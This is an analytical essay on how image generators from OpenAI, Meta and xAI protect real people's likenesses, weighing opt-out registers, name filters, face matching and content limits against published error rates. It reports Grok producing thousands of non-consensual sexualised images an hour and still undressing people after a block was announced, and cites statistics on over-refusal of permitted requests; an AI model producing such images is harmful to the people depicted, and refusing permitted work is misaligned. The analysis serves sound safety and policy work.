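OpenAI has changed its position on still images more than once. In 2023, when ChatGPT made images with DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to block all public figures. ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before passing them on, so "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". An early version sometimes drew public figures even when the prompt didn't name them, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI then extended its block-list and added a classifier to remove generated images of public figures.

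In March 2025, OpenAI largely reversed this policy. GPT-4o's image generator could draw adult public figures by default, subject to rules on sexual, violent and hateful content, and those who objected could opt out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) justifies the change by citing the value of educational, historical, satirical and political images. Joanne Jang of OpenAI, quoted by BGR, added that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it offered the opt-out to anyone its models could depict.

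It isn't clear what this offer means for the schoolteacher, whose main risk comes from edited photographs. By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* told users not to edit images of real people without their explicit consent. Like Sora's later upload rule, this policy forbids misuse but gives OpenAI no way to know whether the schoolteacher consented.

In late 2025, Sora therefore excluded an actor until he opted in, while ChatGPT's image generator could depict the same actor until he opted out. OpenAI said it made Sora's policies tighter because video was more realistic and added motion and sound. That distinction is reasonable for fraud, where a moving, talking face is more convincing, but it matters less to someone who objects to a humiliating picture.

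OpenAI released two more image generators in 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April and Images 2.5 in September. Both check the request before generation and use a reasoning model to check the inputs and the finished picture. For Images 2.5, OpenAI also says it analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can produce a malicious edit.

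These checks screen for images that break OpenAI's policies, such as sexual or deceptive deepfakes. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions the opt-out list, so it is unclear whether the list still operates, or how. Without the list, an inoffensive picture of someone who objects to any picture of themselves could pass every check.

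### What the published rates measure

OpenAI has published many results for these guards, but only the two for DALL·E 3 measure how often public figures appeared. A dash means OpenAI gives no number.

| System | Test | Violations that got through | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 500 artificial prompts for public figures | 0% | – |
| DALL·E 3 | 500 difficult prompts from early users | About 0.7% | – |
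| GPT-4o images | Adversarial conversations by human testers | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o images | Prompts modelled on real use | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Sora 2 | Sexual content with use of likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Images 2.0, instant mode | Images that broke the rules | 3.9% | – |
| Images 2.0, thinking mode | Images that broke the rules | 12.5% | – |
| Images 2.5, main model | All adversarial prompts | 1.1% | – |

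The first result is good but less precise than it looks, because even if none of 500 prompts produces a public figure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. The early version produced public figures in only 2.5% of images in the same test, so the new measures could not have lowered the rate by much.

The second test used prompts from real users that were likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image system blocked another 29.0%. Most of the rest produced pictures without a public figure. These results show good suppression, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

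In the GPT-4o tests, blocking more violations also meant blocking more permitted requests. When OpenAI used only the checks on prompts and outputs, 4.5% of violations in the human testers' conversations got through and the system blocked 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, only 2.9% of violations got through, but the system blocked 14.4% of permitted requests. The full system blocked far fewer permitted requests on prompts closer to ordinary use, so people were probably wrongly refused less often than the adversarial test suggests.

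OpenAI's test of Sora 2 comes closest to addressing likeness, but it measured only whether the output check blocked sexual videos that used someone's likeness. An unauthorised, non-sexual video of Bryan Cranston would not have counted as a failure.

For Images 2.0, OpenAI also reports how much each layer contributes. In instant mode, its grader found 685 images that broke the rules. The image check caught 87.3% of them and the prompt check 77.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss

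0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 2.9%

In fact, both layers missed 3.9%, so they share some blind spots, but each still catches much of what the other misses. In thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing, the checks missed one violating image in eight. OpenAI points out that this mode produces far fewer violating images for the checks to catch. It reports that about 99% of results were safe in both modes, but that figure includes the many adversarial prompts that produced a harmless picture without the checks intervening.

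For Images 2.5, OpenAI groups fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards in an "other" category. Between 1.5% and 1.6% of the prompts in that category led to an unsafe image, depending on the model. Because the category is mixed, these rates can't be used to judge how well the safeguards protect real people.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has independently tested OpenAI's new image generator. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, published before the US midterm elections of November 2026, reported that the generator produced images spreading false claims about candidates in 80% of cases. In December, *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that the generator also readily made fake front pages of real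 newspapers with false claims about European leaders.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, in which at most 0.7% of adversarial political prompts produced an unsafe image. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations count different things. OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, which allows much political satire, while NewsGuard counts images that convey a false claim. For a candidate who appears in a fake scandal, NewsGuard's measure is probably more relevant. Neither test measures how often the system would draw a candidate who had opted out.

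### Checking a face against a register

The opt-out could work by name, by face or both. Blocking a name is enough to stop many requests for a celebrity, but to protect the schoolteacher when someone uploads their photograph, the company would have to compare every uploaded face with a register of the faces of people who have opted out.

False matches build up here as they do on a block-list of voices. Suppose the register has N people, the recogniser has a false match rate of f and the comparisons are independent. A stranger who uploads her own photograph gets through only if all N comparisons correctly find no match, which has a probability of (1 − f)ᴺ. The chance that the system wrongly blocks her is therefore

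1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

The result is close to N × f while that product is small, and then levels off towards certainty.

| People on the register | f = one in a million | f = one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | More than 99.9% |

The system would be usable with 10,000 celebrities on the register, but with a million members of the public it would block most innocent users. To bring the risk of blocking an innocent user back to 1%, the company would need a false match rate of one in 100 million. A stricter cut-off would get closer to that rate but would miss more of the objectors.

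Group photographs are harder still because every face is another chance of a mistake. For a staff photograph with 30 people, a register of 10,000 and a false match rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

In practice, the comparisons aren't independent, because recognisers confuse some people's faces with many others, while other faces almost never cause a false match. The average number of false matches per person is still N × f, but they are concentrated among fewer people, so fewer people are blocked than the formula predicts. However, someone who is blocked because her face resembles an objector's would probably be blocked again if she tried another photograph.

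### Error rates, twins and demographic groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests commercial face recognisers. Under good conditions, such as with visa photographs, the best can reach a false match rate of one in a million while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. Error rates may be much higher for uploads to an image generator, which include old snapshots, faces in profile and pictures that someone has already edited.

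False match rates also differ between groups, often by a factor of 10 to 100 in a large 2019 NIST study. Many algorithms had the highest rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and the lowest for Eastern Europeans, and rates were generally higher for women than for men. Some of the best algorithms had much smaller differences even then, and algorithms have improved since. But any remaining gap widens when each person is compared with everyone on a register. If the rate is one in a million for one group and one in 100,000 for another, a register of 10,000 people would wrongly block about 1% of the first group and 9.5% of the second.

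That example assumes each group is checked against a register of 10,000 people from its own group, because most false matches occur between people of the same sex and similar ancestry. A register consisting mainly of white American actors would produce more false matches for white Americans than the recogniser's average error rate suggests. To find out how often each group would be falsely matched, a company would have to test the recogniser on its own register and users.

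Close relatives are a different problem. NIST tests found that recognisers generally can't tell identical twins apart. If the schoolteacher joins the register and her identical twin uploads a picture of herself, the system will almost certainly block it, no matter how short the list is. It is debatable whether this is an error, since a picture of one twin is also a likeness of the other. A more accurate recogniser can't resolve the conflict between a twin who wants to keep the face out of the generator and a twin who wants to use it.

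To avoid refusing uploads over false matches, the company could ask the user to scan her face live, as Sora did for cameos, and allow the upload if the scan matched the photograph. The teacher's twin, or a stranger who resembled the teacher, could then use her own photograph. But the twin could also pass the scan with the teacher's photograph, and people who wanted to use an old family picture would have nobody to scan.

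The register also raises a question of consent. OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbid customers from using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Objectors could agree to join the register, but checking uploads against it would mean running face recognition on photographs of everyone else, who may not have consented.

### Filtering by name

A filter that looks for names doesn't need face recognition, but it can't distinguish between people who share a name. In late 2024, for example, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the company soon fixed the problem. Until then, ChatGPT couldn't discuss any David Mayer, whether a historian, a user's colleague or the user himself. A few other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian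 mayor ChatGPT had earlier made false claims about.

In an image generator, rewriting the prompt does less harm than cutting off the reply. If DALL·E 3 replaced a name with "a professional basketball player", the user could still get a picture. Someone else with the player's name lost little, because the model had probably never learned to draw him. The replacement would mainly affect him if he wanted his name printed in the image, such as on a birthday card.

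A name filter also has to cover nicknames, alternative spellings and other alphabets. A broader filter catches more of these variants, but also more people who happen to share the name.

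## Meta's Muse Image and likenesses taken from photographs

A name filter doesn't stop a request that relies on a photograph. For three days in July 2026, users of Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, could make such a request by typing the username of a public Instagram account. Meta's software would then collect pictures of the account's owner and make new ones from them.

### Three days in July

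Meta released Muse Image on 7 July. In its announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos*, Meta told users that tagging a username would let Meta AI "use public photos to build a visual that's ready to post". One suggested use was an event invitation. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the feature covered any adult's public account. Account owners didn't have to agree, and Meta didn't tell them when someone made a picture of them.

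Account owners who objected had to turn off two Instagram settings, one for posts and one for Reels, or make their account private. TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026) points out that turning off the settings didn't delete pictures people had already made. The settings' label also mentioned reuse on Instagram itself, so people who were happy to have their posts shared may have had to prevent that sharing to keep their face out of Muse Image.

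Meta later said that it had wanted to give people control over the use of their public content. But an opt-out only helps people who know about the feature, and without notices many account owners would never have known. Only the account's owner could use the switches, even when the photographs showed other people. If a school's public account showed the schoolteacher at a sports day, only the school could turn off reuse. Limiting the feature to adults' accounts also left some children unprotected, because many parents post pictures of their children.

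The talent agency Creative Artists Agency (CAA) objected on 8 July. It demanded "clear, documented consent" before anyone uses a person's likeness (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). SAG-AFTRA told its members, and everyone else on Instagram, to opt out. The union called anything short of a clear opt-in "unacceptable" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

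Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. The company conceded in a note added to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos* judged that the feature probably wouldn't have survived in Europe anyway.

### Why erasing a name wouldn't have helped

When someone tagged an account in a request for a picture, Meta AI pulled publicly visible photographs from the profile, The Decoder reports. The username only told the software where to look, so the model didn't have to associate it with a face. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) explains that the model can combine people, clothing, objects and settings from many reference images, and that users can mix text and images in one prompt. The law firm CMS, in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), describes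 the dispute as being about training an image generator on public posts, which is a separate issue from using photographs when someone requests a picture.

Meta's announcements don't explain how Muse Image represents a face internally. Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024) gives more detail about an earlier feature that let people make pictures of themselves. For each picture, the software turned the user's photographs into an embedding, generated the picture from it and deleted the embedding within seconds.

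If Muse Image works in a similar way, the model may contain nothing about the schoolteacher that a developer could erase. Meta could remove every photograph of her from the training data and use MACE on her name, and a user who supplied her photograph would still get the same result. Among the methods that edit a model, only those for unlearning a face from a photograph address this problem.

Muse Image can also search the web for visual references, which may weaken name erasure even for celebrities. If a developer erased Bill Clinton's name from such a model, a search could still find his photograph and supply it as a reference. Earlier models usually drew a stranger when given an unfamiliar name, but a search could find the schoolteacher's picture if her school's website shows it beside her name. Meta doesn't say whether Muse Image uses search results this way for real people. It tells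 users only that they can generate "certain public figures", without listing them. A developer that wanted to block someone's likeness would have to check the search results as well as the prompt and any uploaded pictures.

### What the withdrawal left in place

Without the tagging feature, users can still upload photographs themselves. As of November 2026, Meta tells users to choose any image on their device and describe the edit they want, or to animate it as a video. The instructions include no step for showing that the people in the picture have agreed. Someone could therefore find and save the same Instagram photographs that the tagging feature used, then upload them.

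How much the extra effort matters probably depends on the user. A similar argument arose in December 2025, when X, Elon Musk's social network, let people edit anyone's posted images with AI in one click. 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) acknowledged that people had always been able to download images and put them into a generator. But by 9 January, Nolan (2026) had reported that researchers found X's chatbot, Grok, producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

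The one-click tool probably contributed, since it let people edit pictures they would never have bothered to download. But Grok also allowed sexualised images, so the episode doesn't show how much convenience matters by itself. Meta's withdrawal probably prevented a lot of casual misuse. It does much less to stop someone who has a grudge against the schoolteacher and may already have her photograph.

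Under Meta's 2025 terms, quoted in BGR's *Meta Might Be Scanning Your Photos Without You Knowing*, users agreed not to upload pictures of anyone they knew to live in Illinois or Texas, unless they had legal authority to consent for that person. Both states have laws on biometric data, such as measurements of faces. The terms gave a teacher in Chicago a protection that a teacher in Ohio lacked, but only if the uploader knew where she lived and kept the promise.

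### Permission tied to an account

Users of Meta's AI apps can still type "@" and a username to add someone to a picture, but the person now has to agree first. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, the person takes a photograph of herself in the app and can add three more, along with a recording of her voice. She then chooses who may use her likeness: only herself, followers she approves, all followers she follows back, or everyone.

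Meta notifies a person whose likeness is in the app when someone posts a picture or video that includes her, and she can delete it. She can also see and delete drafts that others haven't posted. If she deletes her likeness from the app, existing pictures and videos of her remain until she deletes those too.

This is close to Sora's consent system, and it reverses the default that caused the trouble in July. It also gives the software a clear rule, since a user either has permission to add an account or doesn't. But Meta describes these settings only for people added by username. Nothing in its instructions suggests that the upload tool checks them, so a stranger may still be able to upload a photograph of someone who has chosen "only me".

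If a user asks to add someone who hasn't enrolled, Meta invites that person to create a likeness. The schoolteacher can ignore the invitation and remain unavailable, which is the right default. But she would have to enroll her face with Meta to get the notices and the power to delete.

### Matching an uploaded face to its owner

A provider could also check whether the person in an uploaded photograph is the person uploading it. Meta does this when users add extra photographs to improve AI pictures of themselves, comparing the faces with live photographs taken when the users enrolled (Meta, 2025). The software turns both sets into embeddings, checks that they show the same person and deletes the embeddings within seconds. This should prevent someone from enrolling with his own face and then adding pictures of the schoolteacher.

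Owner matching compares each upload with only one person, so it avoids the false matches that build up on a long register. A false match on a register of objectors blocks an innocent user, but in owner matching it lets an impostor through, and a missed match blocks someone who is using her own photograph.

If Meta applied the check to every upload, it would stop most strangers from using the schoolteacher's picture, and she wouldn't have to do anything. It would also block uses that Meta advertises, such as restoring an old family photograph. The company could ask everyone in a picture to enrol and consent, but group photographs would still cause problems. Suppose all 30 people in a staff photograph have agreed, and the recogniser misses 1% of true matches. If the errors are independent, the chance that it correctly matches everyone is

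0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

About a quarter of such photographs would fail the check even though everybody in them had consented. Dead relatives can't enrol at all.

A more practical rule might let anyone crop or brighten a photograph but require a match before the model puts a face into a new scene. Restoring a damaged picture would still be a difficult case, because the model may have to redraw the face.

Face matching also raises a legal problem. Meta's terms for extra photographs ask users to waive claims under the Illinois and Texas biometric laws and to promise that the pictures show nobody else. If a stranger uploads the schoolteacher's photograph, she has not waived any claims, so a company might hesitate to scan her face even to protect her.

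### Limits on what anyone can do to a real person

The remaining option is to ban certain edits regardless of who is in the picture. xAI, the company behind Grok, turned to this in January 2026 after widespread criticism of Grok's sexualised images. On 9 January, it first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could use the tool but didn't restrict what subscribers could make.

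On 14 January, X announced restrictions on the images themselves. DW quotes the statement, which had different rules for editing and generation:

| Use of Grok on X | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Editing photographs of real people | No bikinis or other revealing clothing | Everywhere, including for paying subscribers |
| Generating images of real people | No bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Only where such images are illegal |

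The editing rule offered more protection because it didn't depend on local law. TechSpot reports that X also limited all image creation and editing through the Grok account to subscribers. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X promised to remove posts containing non-consensual nudity.

The block doesn't seem to have worked immediately. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still use Grok on X to undress real people in photographs. X may still have been introducing the change, so first-day reports are a weak measure of how well the finished block worked. They do show that an announcement is poor evidence that a restriction is in force. X's statement also covered only Grok on X, and a rule in one product doesn't necessarily apply to the same model elsewhere.

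This kind of check has to determine whether the picture shows a real person and whether the edit is forbidden, but it doesn't have to identify the person. For uploads, a company can treat every photorealistic person as real. This will sometimes be wrong, because another AI model may have generated the face, but the user loses little. Deciding what counts as revealing is harder, and a strict rule would also affect a swimmer editing her own competition photographs.

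Even a good check can let through many images on a large service. If, hypothetically, users made 5,000 forbidden requests an hour and the check missed 2%, Grok would still produce 100 forbidden images an hour. The provider would also have to suspend people who kept trying.

Meta told Axios that Muse Image has protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, but its statement didn't include error rates. Sexual images are one of the easier categories to define. Defamation is especially hard for software to judge, because a picture of a schoolteacher in handcuffs may be false and damaging or may illustrate a real arrest, and the picture alone doesn't show which.

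### A person with no account

Suppose the schoolteacher has no Meta account and isn't on any register. Account permissions protect her from tagging because she has no enrolled likeness for anyone to use. But they don't stop anyone from uploading a photo of her, which is the greater risk to her.

Owner matching would protect her best because it would stop a stranger from using her photograph for any purpose, including making an inoffensive picture that she doesn't want to exist. However, Meta describes this check only for people adding photographs of themselves, and extending it to every upload would make the product much less useful.

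Content limits protect the schoolteacher less fully, but a provider can apply them to every upload without knowing who she is and still allow family photographs. They also cover the sexual images likely to do her the most harm. For most general image generators, they seem the best place to start, with owner matching added for edits that put a real person in a new scene. Content limits wouldn't stop unwelcome pictures that break no rule, and if she had no account, she wouldn't be notified when someone made such a picture.

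If a harmful picture got through, she might need to prove that it was artificial. Muse Image adds an invisible watermark called Content Seal, which Meta says survives cropping and screenshots. But Sarwar (2026), in *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse*, reports that in a Reuters analysis, Meta's detector missed more than half of Muse Image's pictures after simple cropping. So if the detector failed to flag a picture of her, that would not show the picture was real, though other people might take it that way.
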